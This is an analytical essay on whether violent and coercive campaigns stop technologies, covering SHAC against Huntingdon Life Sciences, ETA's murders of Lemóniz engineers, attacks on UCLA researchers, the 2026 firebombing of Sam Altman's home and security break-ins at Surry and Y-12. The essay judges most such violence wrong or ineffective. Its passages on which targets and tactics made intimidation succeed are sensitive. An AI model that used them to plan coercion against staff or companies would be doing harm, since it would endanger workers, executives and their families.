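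An American investment firm rescued Huntingdon in January 2001. In July, when the company was reportedly hours from bankruptcy, the British government arranged for the Bank of England to provide the banking services that no commercial bank would. The Bank of England did not need Huntingdon's fees and had no customers to lose, so it did not have to weigh one against the other, as the ordinary suppliers who left had done. Ellefsen and Busher write that SHAC never again came so close to its goal.

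### Home visits and a coalition, 2001–2007

In February 2001 attackers hit Huntingdon's chief executive, Brian Cass, with a pickaxe handle outside his home. Somebody also assaulted the marketing director on his own doorstep. SHAC's spokesperson condemned the attacks. Such assaults remained exceptional, and intimidation at home was far more common. The drug companies' trade association recorded 135 "home visits" in 2001, 60 incidents of property damage and seven attacks that caused slight injuries. Activists also falsely accused people connected with Huntingdon of being paedophiles in letters to their neighbours.

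The number of firms that gave in is uncertain. Ellefsen and Busher count more than 250 over the whole campaign. *An Animal Rights Campaign* (Nasser, 2006) gives more than 50 for 2003 and more than 100 for each of the next two years, which adds up to more than 250 in three years. The police may have got some of these numbers from SHAC, whose website had announced 100 departures for 2004. Campaigners had an obvious reason to publish a long list. Still, Huntingdon's executives, who had no reason to invent departures, agreed that many partners had left.

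Nasser, a detective sergeant in Lancashire, describes a group of firms that did not give in. Japanese companies provided about a fifth of Huntingdon's business, and SHAC set out to target them all. In 2003 its targets included two chemical companies in Lancashire that belonged to Asahi Glass and employed over 170 people. Over the campaign, their staff received more than 1,000 letters, 10,000 emails and 4,000 telephone calls, along with two hoax bombs.

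The Japanese companies were competitors, but they agreed that none of them would give in. They shared the cost of a High Court injunction, obtained in October 2003, that let police arrest protesters who broke its terms. The police suggested that the companies pin up, in their workplaces, photographs of the protesters. Employees could then see that the movement they feared had about twenty people in their region.

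Lancashire police logged 115 incidents in the first nine months of 2003, 47 in the next nine months and 19 in the nine after that. By April 2005, SHAC had taken the Asahi companies off its list of targets. Nasser had a strong reason to credit the police, because he was writing an entry for a policing prize. But Asahi Glass also decided in 2005 to invest over £20 million in its Lancashire plant, which it would probably not have done if the threats were still serious.

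The coalition worked for much the same reason that nervous suppliers can cause others to leave. If every member stays, the activists have to divide their efforts among them all, and the members can share legal costs. But some of the pressure moved to other people. Mills found that in February 2004 all 19 home visits involving criminal damage were to employees of three Japanese drug companies. In September there were 13, to employees of seven unrelated firms. Mills thinks SHAC turned to small suppliers partly because they couldn't afford injunctions.

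SHAC could still frighten large institutions. In September 2005, Huntingdon's directors were in New York to celebrate their parent company's listing on the stock exchange. Activists had visited the homes of exchange officials and vandalised boats at a yacht club. Minutes before trading was due to start, the exchange called off the listing. It listed the company on its electronic market the following year, after Huntingdon sued.

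### Arrests and the fate of the company

On 1 May 2007, about 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium and arrested about 30 people, including SHAC's three founders. Prosecutors charged 15 of them with conspiracy to blackmail. In British law, blackmail covers an unwarranted demand, made with threats, that is meant to cause somebody else a loss, even if the blackmailer receives no money. Telling a supplier to drop a customer or face the consequences fits that description. In 2009 the founders received prison sentences of nine to eleven years. The court heard that damage and security had cost the targeted firms £12.6 million, according to The Independent's *Animal rights group ends 15-year campaign against experiments at Huntingdon*.

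The campaign ended gradually. A former organiser recalled that there were around 800 demonstrations worldwide in 2008, and activists on the European mainland carried out a series of arson attacks in 2009. But in Britain both lawful and unlawful protests declined steadily from 2006 to 2010. Further convictions followed, and SHAC announced in August 2014 that it was closing, blaming government repression.

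Huntingdon outlived the campaign. In 2002 it moved its corporate home to the United States, partly because the law there let shareholders stay anonymous. In 2009 its owners took it off the stock market. Understanding Animal Research's *Ten years old and nothing gained* (2009) called Huntingdon a strong business even in a recession, though the organisation exists to defend animal research. In 2012 the company made only a marginal profit on turnover of £73 million. In 2015 it and Harlan, a breeder of laboratory animals, took the joint name Envigo. Covance, a much larger testing company, bought Envigo's laboratory testing business in 2019 and kept the Huntingdon site open.

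SHAC therefore failed at its stated aim, but it made Huntingdon more expensive to run and drove it away from public investors, who might have questioned its treatment of animals. Once the company was privately owned, lawful critics could no longer put pressure on it by buying a few shares and speaking at its annual meeting.

### What the secret wing did to the open one

The moderate SHAC members whom Ellefsen interviewed agreed with Huntingdon's executives that fear of the secret wing had caused many of the campaign's successes against businesses. A firm that received a polite letter from SHAC could not know whether militants would visit later. Some moderates considered the militants a liability, but organisers said that hostile press coverage helped by making the movement look much more dangerous than it was.

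The same association made the organisers vulnerable. SHAC officially kept its distance from the secret groups but usually avoided condemning them, though it promptly criticised the assault on Cass. According to Faunalytics's summary, moderates knew that not condemning the militants was risky but thought they owed them solidarity. When the police cracked down, they mainly targeted the organisers, who were much easier to find than the arsonists because their names were known and they ran stalls and a website.

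Some of the people the police arrested may not have been moderates. Ellefsen and Busher note that, according to evidence at the trials, some members of the open organisation had also taken part in secret actions. Prosecutors could reasonably argue that choosing the targets and publishing their details was part of the threat. Even so, the repression also harmed ordinary supporters. Ellefsen (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences*, finds that it discouraged lawful protest, radicalised some activists and made matters worse for the companies it was supposed to protect.

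The last two effects appear in the interviews. A court had jailed the three founders for six months in November 2001. One activist said people then reasoned that if shouting outside the laboratory led to arrest, they might as well do something more serious. Another remembered secret actions becoming more frequent and severe as the police clamped down on open ones. But the arrests eventually worked, because without organisers to choose targets and coordinate the pressure, the secret groups had no realistic chance of closing Huntingdon.

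By then SHAC was isolated even among other animal advocates, many of whom criticised it heavily. Several of the activists Ellefsen and Busher interviewed had concluded that they needed public support after all. One said people felt they had hit a wall and now had to be "nicer and quieter". Younger activists turned to campaigning on veganism and farming, where they had to persuade millions of shoppers, who were too numerous to intimidate individually.

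### Why nobody was killed

In 15 years SHAC's supporters never used lethal force, and they seldom attacked anybody physically. Fear of prison can't fully explain this, because some activists kept setting fires despite the risk of long sentences.

Ellefsen and Busher think the activists restrained themselves for practical and moral reasons. Early on, property damage and threats were enough to make firms leave, so worse violence seemed pointless. Later, activists still believed they needed a large, open campaign, which a killing would have wrecked. Many also believed in avoiding harm to all animals, including humans, although some ALF members stretched this principle to treat arson as non-violent. In 2009 a group that had claimed an arson attack in Germany announced it was prepared to do physical harm, but no wider escalation followed.

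This account is weaker because the researchers did not ask about restraint in their interviews, and most of the activists they spoke to came from the open part of the campaign. People who have been to prison for a campaign also have good reason to remember it as principled. But Mills, who was on the other side, agrees that extremists had many chances to assault people and very rarely took them. When they did, it was usually because somebody had caught them damaging property.

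The campaign was dangerous despite its restraint, since the firebombs under cars could have killed somebody by accident. Ellefsen and Busher point out that there were fewer letter bombs than in earlier decades but many more small attacks, which together seem to have affected the targets more. The earlier bombs probably also made the threats more effective. A note signed by the ALF was frightening in 2003 because people remembered what others had done under such names.

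### A farm and two university laboratories

The family that owned Darley Oaks, a farm in Staffordshire, had already endured about five years of harassment when activists stole their relative's body in 2004. In August 2005, ten months after the theft, they announced that they would stop breeding guinea pigs and said they hoped the thieves would return the body. The thieves didn't, and police found it in woodland the following May, after one of four people convicted of blackmailing the family told them where to look.

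The theft probably hastened the closure, since the family linked the two, but they might have given up anyway after five years of other attacks. An activist told Ellefsen and Busher that the theft was a "master stroke" in the short term, like something the mafia would do, but a public relations disaster in the long term. Strangers were still bringing it up years later. Another activist thought the movement had lost from that day on.

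Ellefsen and Busher say that activists never repeated the tactic. That may be true of Britain, but Mills records that in 2009 extremists desecrated the grave of the mother of Daniel Vasella, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, and burned a property he owned in Austria. Comments on news reports were mostly sympathetic to Vasella. The activists responsible either had not learned from the reaction to Darley Oaks or did not care about it.

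The University of Cambridge wanted to build a centre for brain research on monkeys. A planning inspector recommended refusing permission, but the government overruled him in November 2003. Two months later the university dropped the project because the expected cost had risen too far. Part of that cost was security, so protesters contributed to the decision, but primate research at Cambridge continued in existing buildings.

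Some of the same campaigners then targeted the University of Oxford, which had started building a new laboratory to house animals it kept at several older sites. In July 2004 the contractor left, after shareholders in its parent company received threatening letters, and construction stopped for more than a year. The university found another contractor and kept its name secret. By then the government openly backed the project, and students had begun to march in favour of it. The laboratory opened in 2008.

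Campaigners won most easily against businesses with few resources and against a project that was still being planned. A family breeding guinea pigs could turn to other farming, and Cambridge could drop its project before building anything. Oxford would have had to abandon a half-built laboratory in the middle of its science area, and ministers were determined not to let activists win. Secrecy also helped the targets, because activists can't threaten a supplier or investor, such as a builder in Oxford or a shareholder in Huntingdon, without knowing who it is.

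### Did the experiments stop or move?

Activists tried to close Huntingdon so that fewer animals would be used in laboratories. Official counts offer little sign that they achieved this aim. According to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals Great Britain 2013* (2014), researchers in Great Britain started 2.62 million procedures in 2001 and 4.12 million in 2013, an increase of 57 per cent. Most of the increase came from breeding genetically altered mice, because the government counted a birth as a procedure if the animal's altered genes might harm it. Procedures other than breeding, and what happened in commercial laboratories such as Huntingdon's, are a fairer measure of the campaign.

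| Year | Stage of the campaign | Procedures other than breeding altered animals | All procedures at commercial organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Before SHAC | 2.40 million | 1.33 million |
| 2005 | Near its peak | 1.87 million | 0.91 million |
| 2008 | After the mass arrests | 2.27 million | 1.33 million |
| 2013 | Last full year | 2.02 million | 1.09 million |

The first two rows alone don't show that the campaign was working, because total procedures had been falling since the late 1980s, long before SHAC existed. Commercial work then grew by almost half between 2005 and 2008, which included some of the campaign's most intense years, and fell again in 2009, when the campaign was weaker but the economy was in recession. The Home Office attributes the difference between companies and universities to the growth of genetic research and a decline in toxicology, the safety testing that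 was Huntingdon's main business. It doesn't mention activists, though a statistical bulletin might not be expected to.

The number of procedures on macaques and other Old World monkeys rose by 56 per cent between 1997 and 2008, because companies needed them for more legally required tests. This weakens the case that SHAC reduced commercial testing, since few animals mattered more to campaigners. The use of marmosets fell sharply over the same period, which the Home Office attributes to changes in research.

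Legal requirements also make it likely that closing Huntingdon would have moved much of its work elsewhere. In 2013, 92 per cent of toxicology procedures in Great Britain were done to meet at least one legal or regulatory requirement. A drug company that broke with Huntingdon would need another laboratory, because it still had to test its drug before selling it. Some of this work may have gone abroad, but the British figures can't show how much. The total for the European Union, which leaves out the breeding of altered animals, fell by more than half a million between 2008 and 2011, so there was no obvious surge on the continent, but those figures don't cover Asia or the United States.

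Supply recovered too, at least for guinea pigs. In 2013, eight years after Darley Oaks announced that it would stop breeding them, researchers started about 26,000 procedures on guinea pigs, twice as many as the year before. British law requires researchers to use guinea pigs bred for the purpose, so other breeders must have been supplying laboratories.

The large fall in animal procedures in Great Britain came after SHAC had ended. Procedures peaked in 2015 and dropped to 2.54 million in 2025, the lowest number since the present law took effect in the 1980s, according to the Home Office's *Annual Statistics of Scientific Procedures on Living Animals, Great Britain 2025* (2026). Experiments, as distinct from breeding, accounted for 1.32 million. The Home Office says that the yearly number depends on scientific priorities, the economy and new technologies, and that pandemic lockdowns may explain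 part of a sharp drop in 2020. Campaigners may have helped by pressing for alternatives to animals, but by 2025 Britain had not had a campaign like SHAC's for more than a decade.

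## Violence against engineers, scientists and executives

Huntingdon's chief executive kept his job after attackers beat him outside his home, but attacks on individuals can still stop a project. A half-built reactor needs people who know its design, and few engineers may be able to replace a murdered colleague. The larger effect is usually on the rest of the staff, most of whom could find other work. If enough of them leave, the owner may be unable to finish the project even with money, permits and machinery.

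Violence against a project's staff can fail for several reasons. Other people may have the same skills as the victims. Staff may stay in their jobs out of anger or loyalty, and a government may pay for guards indefinitely because it doesn't want to reward murder. If a rival is building the same thing, stopping one project may do little to stop the technology.

### The campaign against Lemóniz

The Basque nuclear plant at Lemóniz comes closest to showing that this kind of violence can work. In 1972 the electricity company Iberduero began building two reactors there, on the coast of northern Spain less than 40 kilometres from Bilbao, but neither ever produced electricity. *Controversia nuclear en España* (Fernández, Cuevas and Vergara, 2021) describes them as the first of six that planners wanted in the Basque Country.

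Opponents thought the plant was unsafe and that too many people lived near it. Engineers who defended it pointed out that the region generated less than half of the electricity it used. In February 1978, the two sides argued for over two hours in a church in front of more than a thousand people. Spaniards elsewhere knew much less about the subject. In a survey that year, 62 per cent said they didn't know what nuclear energy was.

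Iberduero kept building the plant despite a large peaceful campaign against it. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case histories at Swarthmore College, campaigners handed in 150,000 signatures in July 1976. More than 50,000 people marched near the coast that August, and more than 150,000 marched in Bilbao in 1977. Other opponents refused to pay their electricity bills or took fishing boats to the cove where the plant was being built.

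ETA, an armed group fighting for an independent Basque state, began attacking the Lemoniz nuclear power plant in 1977. It bombed the site in 1978, killing two workers, and again in 1979, killing another, according to *Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant* by Arozamena Ayala and Ramirez de Okariz. The Civil Guard, a national police force, fatally shot an ETA member during one attack, and in June 1979 one of its officers shot a woman dead at an anti-nuclear demonstration in Navarre. Fernández and colleagues put the number of attacks on the plant's installations at more than 300.

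The bombs delayed construction without ending it. In late 1980 the Spanish government gave permission to store nuclear fuel at the site.

### The murders of José María Ryan and Ángel Pascual

On 29 January 1981 ETA kidnapped José María Ryan, chief engineer of the Lemóniz plant, and gave Iberduero a week to demolish it. On 6 February a large demonstration in Bilbao called for Ryan's release. Iberduero announced that it would accept whatever the Basque authorities decided about the plant, according to the Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia, a Basque encyclopedia. ETA killed Ryan anyway, and his body turned up that night. A general strike followed, the first strike against ETA.

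Iberduero suspended the work and waited for political backing. The Basque government wanted the plant to open, on conditions that included a share of the profits, and took over its management in 1982. On 5 May that year, ETA murdered Ángel Pascual, who had become the project's leading engineer. The technical staff then refused to return to work, and construction never resumed.

Ryan's murder had interrupted the work, and Pascual's showed the staff that his successor might also be killed. The Basque government's support was of little use if nobody would work at the site. ETA had demanded demolition, but the abandoned buildings were still standing in 2020, when the Basque government was looking for money to turn the site into a fish farm.

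### Why the plant never opened

Spain's Socialists won the October 1982 election after promising to limit nuclear power. Their government halted work on five unfinished reactors in 1984, including the two at Lemóniz, and made the halt permanent in 1994. Fernández and colleagues attribute this moratorium largely to falling demand for electricity and the rising cost of financing projects that could take a decade to build. Felipe González, the prime minister at the time, later cited safety instead, along with the burden of radioactive waste that nobody could get rid of.

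ETA's killings can't explain the whole moratorium. The government also cancelled two reactors at Valdecaballeros and one at Trillo, where no engineers had been murdered. Both sites are far from the Basque Country, and the three reactors made up about 62 per cent of the cancelled capacity.

Weak demand explains why the government dropped some reactors better than it explains which ones it dropped. The first reactor at Lemóniz was close to completion when ETA kidnapped Ryan. The government let builders finish two others, Trillo I and Vandellós II, which didn't start up until 1988. If cost had been the only consideration, the government would probably have kept the reactor that needed the least work.

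Unlike those sites, Lemóniz faced both ETA and exceptionally strong local opposition, and it is hard to separate their effects. The writers cited by Fernández and colleagues disagree on how much ETA mattered. Some give the group a leading role, while others think that popular rejection decided the outcome and that ETA only delayed construction.

However, the delay may have been decisive. If the first reactor had been running by 1984, the Socialists would probably have left it alone, as they did Spain's other working reactors. Because ETA had kept it unfinished, the new government could cancel it along with the other unfinished reactors. But ETA might never have targeted Lemóniz if so many people had not already been marching against it. Most likely, the murders stopped construction, and public hostility and the moratorium then kept it from restarting.

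ETA tried the same approach on other projects. Around 1990 it attacked the builders of the Leizarán motorway, and the authorities changed the route. In 2008 it murdered Inaxio Uria, whose company was helping to build a high-speed railway, but construction continued, perhaps because a railway contractor is easier to replace than the chief engineer of a nuclear plant.

### The split among the plant's opponents

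The murders put peaceful campaigners in a difficult position. Javier Olaberri, a Basque member of parliament who opposed the plant, complained after Ryan's death that anti-nuclear people had never been less able to defend their ideas. He accused ETA of exploiting one of the few popular struggles that still worked to provide cover for an armed campaign that was losing direction.

Others in the movement sided with ETA, or at least avoided criticising it. When the Basque government called a march after Pascual's murder, the slogan condemned terrorism without naming ETA, and the political parties and trade unions marched separately. During the 1980s Herri Batasuna, a party close to ETA, absorbed much of the anti-nuclear movement into its own strategy, so people who had joined to keep a reactor off their coast could end up in a campaign mainly for independence.

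The Auñamendi encyclopedia introduces the kidnapping with the remark that violence would achieve what popular pressure had not. This is a fair description of 1981 and 1982, but it leaves out the possibility that the peaceful campaign would have won a little later, under a government that was already looking for reactors to cancel. Basque politicians had also proposed a referendum on the plant. The Spanish government argued that energy policy was not theirs to decide, so the plant's opponents never got to test their support in a vote.

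### Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles

Animal rights militants used similar methods against scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In June 2006 attackers tried to firebomb the home of Lynn Fairbanks, who studied monkeys there, but they left the device outside an elderly neighbour's house by mistake and it failed to ignite. Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist who studied vision in monkeys, had been facing protests at his home, where there were young children. That August he gave up primate research, emailed the activists "You win" and asked them to leave his family alone.

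The activists had made a specific demand, and Ringach met it and told them that they were the reason, so the cause is clearer than in most cases of coercion. But UCLA's other laboratories did not depend on Ringach's and could carry on. The militants turned to other researchers. In 2007 they flooded the home of Edythe London, who studied addiction, and in 2008 an incendiary device charred her front door. London kept working and defended her research in the Los Angeles Times.

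In March 2009 somebody burned David Jentsch's car outside his house. Jentsch, who studied addiction and schizophrenia in monkeys and other animals, responded by founding a local version of Pro-Test, the student group that had marched in favour of Oxford's new laboratory. In April several hundred people rallied on campus in support of animal research. Ringach later joined the public defence and debated critics of animal experiments at UCLA in 2010. Jentsch carried on after receiving razor blades and a threatening note in the post that year.

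Ringach had faced the activists with little public support. By 2009 the university had gone to court to restrain them, and several colleagues were willing to speak up. This support may have worked much like the Japanese companies' agreement not to abandon Huntingdon. Personal circumstances may also explain the difference, because a parent of small children has more to fear from a firebomb at home. It is impossible to tell from the rally how many students quietly chose another field after hearing about the attacks.

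### Theodore Kaczynski's manifesto

Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, wanted to bring down industrial society. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23, including a computer scientist and a geneticist. In 1995 he offered to stop killing people if a major newspaper printed his 35,000-word manifesto. The Washington Post published it that September and split the cost with The New York Times. The attorney general and the director of the FBI had recommended publication, partly because they hoped a reader would recognise the author.

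Kaczynski's brother and sister-in-law recognised the ideas and phrasing in the essay, and the FBI arrested him in April 1996. His threat won him a large readership but also ended his campaign, and nobody gave up a technology because of it. The newspapers probably gave in because printing an essay would do very little harm compared with another death.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco that belong to Sam Altman. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m., a man hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, who was carrying incendiary devices, a lighter and a jug of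 kerosene. An FBI agent, Villalobos, swore to this account in a federal court filing, *Criminal Complaint* (2026). The court papers don't name Altman or OpenAI, but both confirmed they were the targets, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

Police also found a three-part document. In the first part, titled "Your Last Warning", the writer said he had killed or tried to kill Altman, advocated killing others, and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part discussed "our impending extinction". The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Villalobos wrote that Moreno-Gama appeared to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

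San Francisco prosecutors brought two counts of attempted murder against the man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home, along with charges of attempted arson and explosives offences (SF District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty in May. The state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life (Associated Press, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*, 2026).

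Federal prosecutors added a charge of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and one of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten more. Federal law counts incendiary devices such as Molotov cocktails as firearms. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US Attorney for the Northern District of California said the government would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

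His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and blamed an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward also said the defendant has autism, Fox News reported. At a hearing on 8 July, the defence described his condition at the time as acute psychosis. The court heard that his diagnosis would qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment, but Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for now. The judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, ABC7 San Francisco reported.

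Police suspected that he had help, at least partly because of a phone call. According to Maxwell, a young woman had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, and officers were trying to identify her. She may have been an accomplice, but the request could have had an innocent explanation. A later report of gunfire near Altman's home is a separate matter because nobody has established a motive.

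If Moreno-Gama wrote the document, he stated a political motive. He may also have been psychotic, in which case it is hard to say how much of his reasoning came from what he had read about AI and how much from his illness.

The attack was also unlikely to stop the technology. Altman's death would have left OpenAI's engineers, computers and models in place, and its competitors would have kept working. In principle, a wave of attacks could make AI staff unwilling to go to work, as happened at Lemóniz. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that San Francisco police had responded to several threats against employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Five days after the firebombing, a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby behind an employee and told a guard that a top executive was going to be killed.

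Ellis and colleagues describe executives reconsidering their security and the way they talk about their products, not abandoning the products. The second change could even be harmful for people worried about AI, because an executive who thinks that frank talk about danger attracts attackers has a reason to say less about it.

### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

The attack strengthened an older complaint that warning people AI could wipe out humanity can encourage violence. If listeners believe that a few executives are about to get everyone killed, attacking one of them can look like self-defence. The document in this case seems to follow this reasoning, since it both discusses extinction and calls for killing executives. Critics also cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argued in Time magazine in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by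 airstrike.

Yudkowsky answers that he was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, and that violence by individuals would not stop AI. The belief that AI may kill everyone doesn't imply that killing an executive would help. Someone with that belief should worry that an attack would discredit the people asking for regulation while the companies carried on building AI.

This reply is good, but it assumes that violence doesn't work, and murder probably did stop the work at Lemóniz. A campaigner who opposes violence only because it fails might change their mind if it started to succeed. Campaigners who say that murder is wrong whether or not it works give a firmer assurance that they won't turn to it.

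Another reply is that the warnings don't come only from activists. In 2023, Altman signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If such statements amount to incitement, the heads of AI companies share the blame. And if the danger is real, keeping quiet about it could lead to far more deaths than speaking would.

The many people who have heard these warnings without hurting anyone are also evidence in the campaigners' favour, but not conclusive evidence. If a message pushed one listener in a million towards violence, an audience of ten million would still contain ten attackers. One suspect, whose lawyer says he was psychotic, isn't enough to estimate the real rate. Speakers can still avoid some risk by not calling particular executives murderers, an accusation that adds nothing to an argument about what AI systems might do.

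### What the attack did to AI safety groups

PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, condemned the attack. So did Stop AI, a group known for blockading OpenAI's offices, and others in the field. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the organisation. He had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Discord banned him after the attack.

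This contact was slight, averaging a little over one message a month. Holding a group responsible for everyone who joins an open forum would be unreasonable, and moderators could hardly have predicted a firebombing from one ambiguous post.

In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a co-founder of Stop AI. Stop AI said that he had assaulted another member and seemed to have given up on non-violence, and that it had alerted the police and the AI companies. These AI groups have been much quicker to distance themselves from violence than SHAC's moderates, who mostly avoided condemning the militants out of solidarity. This should make it harder for opponents to treat the AI groups as the public face of violence.

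So far there is little evidence that the firebombing did lasting harm to AI safety groups, though it gave them bad publicity. Fortune called the suspect an "AI doomer" in a headline, a mocking label also applied to many people who have never considered violence, and PauseAI had to account publicly for his messages. But prosecutors named one man and no organisation in their charges.

Violence may lead companies to monitor activists more closely. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported on Anthropic's plans in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. Such a system could treat lawful campaigners as security risks. The April attack may have encouraged the plans, but so may the threats Anthropic itself had received, and no public evidence connects the system to the Altman case.

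Krištopaitytė also reported that 52 per cent of Americans were worried about AI, so the attack evidently hadn't made the worry disreputable. But people can share a fear and still distrust the groups that campaign on it. To show that the groups lost standing, someone would need to compare their membership, donations or access to officials before and after April 2026, and check whether groups with no connection to the suspect fared better.

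## Breaking in or causing a fault to show that safeguards are weak

Operators of nuclear plants can't publish the details of their security without helping an attacker, so the public has to take it largely on trust. Some opponents have tested it themselves. The appeal of an unauthorised test is that people don't have to trust the judgment of the activists who carry it out. If a company says that no outsider can reach its reactor building and activists then hang a banner from the roof, people can see that the company was wrong.

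A break-in shows only that certain people could get to a certain place on one occasion. It doesn't show that they could have damaged anything important there, and it is no evidence about corroded pipes or badly trained staff. It is also a poor guide to how often intruders would succeed. If guards stop four out of five groups, an organisation that sends one group to each of five plants has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one in, and the newspapers will probably report that one.

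### Two trainees at Surry

On 7 May 1979, staff inspecting new fuel at the Surry nuclear power station in Virginia found that somebody had tampered with the plastic liners on 62 of 64 fuel assemblies (bundles of fuel rods) and poured a caustic substance onto them. This was about six weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-12, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979) describes the storage building as locked and alarmed. People needed a coded card to enter, which the company issued only after a background check.

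About a month later, two employees training to be reactor operators, William Kuykendall and James Merrill, held a press conference and admitted it. They said they had wanted to dramatise safety problems at the plant. The NRC investigated and refuted most of their claims, according to The Texas Observer (1981). That verdict is hard to check now. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2016) records that staff could not find any files on the case.

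The physical damage may have been slight. NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant* reports that a vice-president of the electricity company said the fuel seemed to have suffered very little damage, if any. The company had an interest in saying so, but the regulator also wrote of "attempted" damage. The fuel had not yet been in a reactor and was not radioactive.

Kuykendall and Merrill proved that an employee with a valid card could tamper with nearly all of a batch of new fuel without anyone stopping him. They also showed, presumably without meaning to, that one safeguard worked, since inspectors found the substance before the fuel went into the reactor. Neither fact could confirm a wider complaint about how the company ran its plant, because a claim that a pump is unsafe, for example, needs evidence about the pump.

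In October 1979 a judge threw out charges of conspiracy, breaking and entering, and minor property damage against the two men, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-12A, Attempted Damage to New Fuel Assemblies* (1979). The judge did so mainly because the company had allowed both men to enter the plant's vital areas without an escort. The jury convicted them of intentionally damaging a facility that supplied the public with electricity, and gave each the minimum sentence of two years in prison.

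### Official attention to insiders

The Texas Observer reported that security analysts saw Surry and another incident as the start of a new problem, malicious acts by insiders, and that researchers then paid more attention to it. In June 1980 Congress made sabotage of nuclear plants a federal crime. In 1983 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Additional Improvements Needed In Physical Security At Nuclear Powerplants* that employees, not outsiders, had caused the most serious security events. The GAO counted 11 suspected deliberate acts against equipment in vital areas between 1980 and mid-1982, and supported a proposed rule on background checks and continued observation of staff.

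Surry was probably only part of the reason for this. The auditors did not name the case, and the NRC attributed the later incidents to disgruntled employees and labour disputes. The NRC's 1977 rules already required plants to protect themselves against an insider "in any position". Background checks might not have stopped Kuykendall and Merrill, since the company had already screened the people it gave cards to.

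Tighter security could make a plant less safe. One manager told the auditors about a computer system that tracked who was in which room. If an operator rushed out of the control room in an emergency and forgot to use their card, the system would not open the door to any other vital area. So campaigners worried about reactor accidents can't assume that extra locks make a plant safer.

### Three pacifists at Y-12

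The Y-12 National Security Complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed, cut through its fences and reached the uranium building. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood, struck a corner with hammers and sang hymns. When a guard eventually came, they offered the guard bread and surrendered, according to the Sixth Circuit's ruling in their appeal, *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015).

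The inspector general of the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the site, published findings a month later. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes failures at nearly every step:

- A camera covering the place where the three got in had been out of service for about six months.
- A second camera did show them, but the officer operating it didn't notice.
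- Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside.
- Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work.
- The first officer to arrive saw the trespassers only when they walked up to the car to surrender.

Official checks had missed the weaknesses that the break-in at Y-12 exposed. Managers had considered Y-12 one of the better sites, largely because they relied on reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. Two months before the break-in, an official review had found that the alarm system was very likely to detect intruders, but had not examined how the guards would respond. The three pacifists tested the fences, cameras and guards together, and the guards had no time to prepare.

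After the break-in, DOE inspectors prepared a surprise test for the guards, but in August somebody sent a copy to the guards' employer. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) found that the questions had circulated widely among the guards, Security Magazine reported. An earlier inquiry, in 2004, had received reports of improper conduct in security tests at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

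### What changed at Y-12

The plant shut down for 15 days. Within 24 hours, managers gave cameras the highest priority for repair, and workers soon fixed the broken one. The site added barriers around the uranium building and cancelled plans to cut 70 security jobs. The inspector general wrote that the breach might, ironically, have been an important "wake-up" call. The breach very likely prompted these changes, since they came so quickly and managers had known about the backlog of repairs but left it alone.

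The longer-term changes were less impressive. The GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014) traced the changes at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the DOE responsible for Y-12. The agency reversed some earlier cost-cutting reforms. It also reorganised its security office twice, with the second reorganisation largely undoing the first, and started an inspection programme that it soon dropped. Some of its officials described the period as "chaotic" or "dysfunctional".

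False and nuisance alarms, which may have made the guards complacent before the break-in, also continued. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) found that they made up more than 35 per cent of alarms in an average month between May 2012 and July 2014. By then Y-12 had finished a security upgrade costing more than $50 million, which it had planned since 2004, so the pacifists' break-in did not prompt it. The upgrade increased the number of false alarms because the new system was more sensitive and still relied on old sensors.

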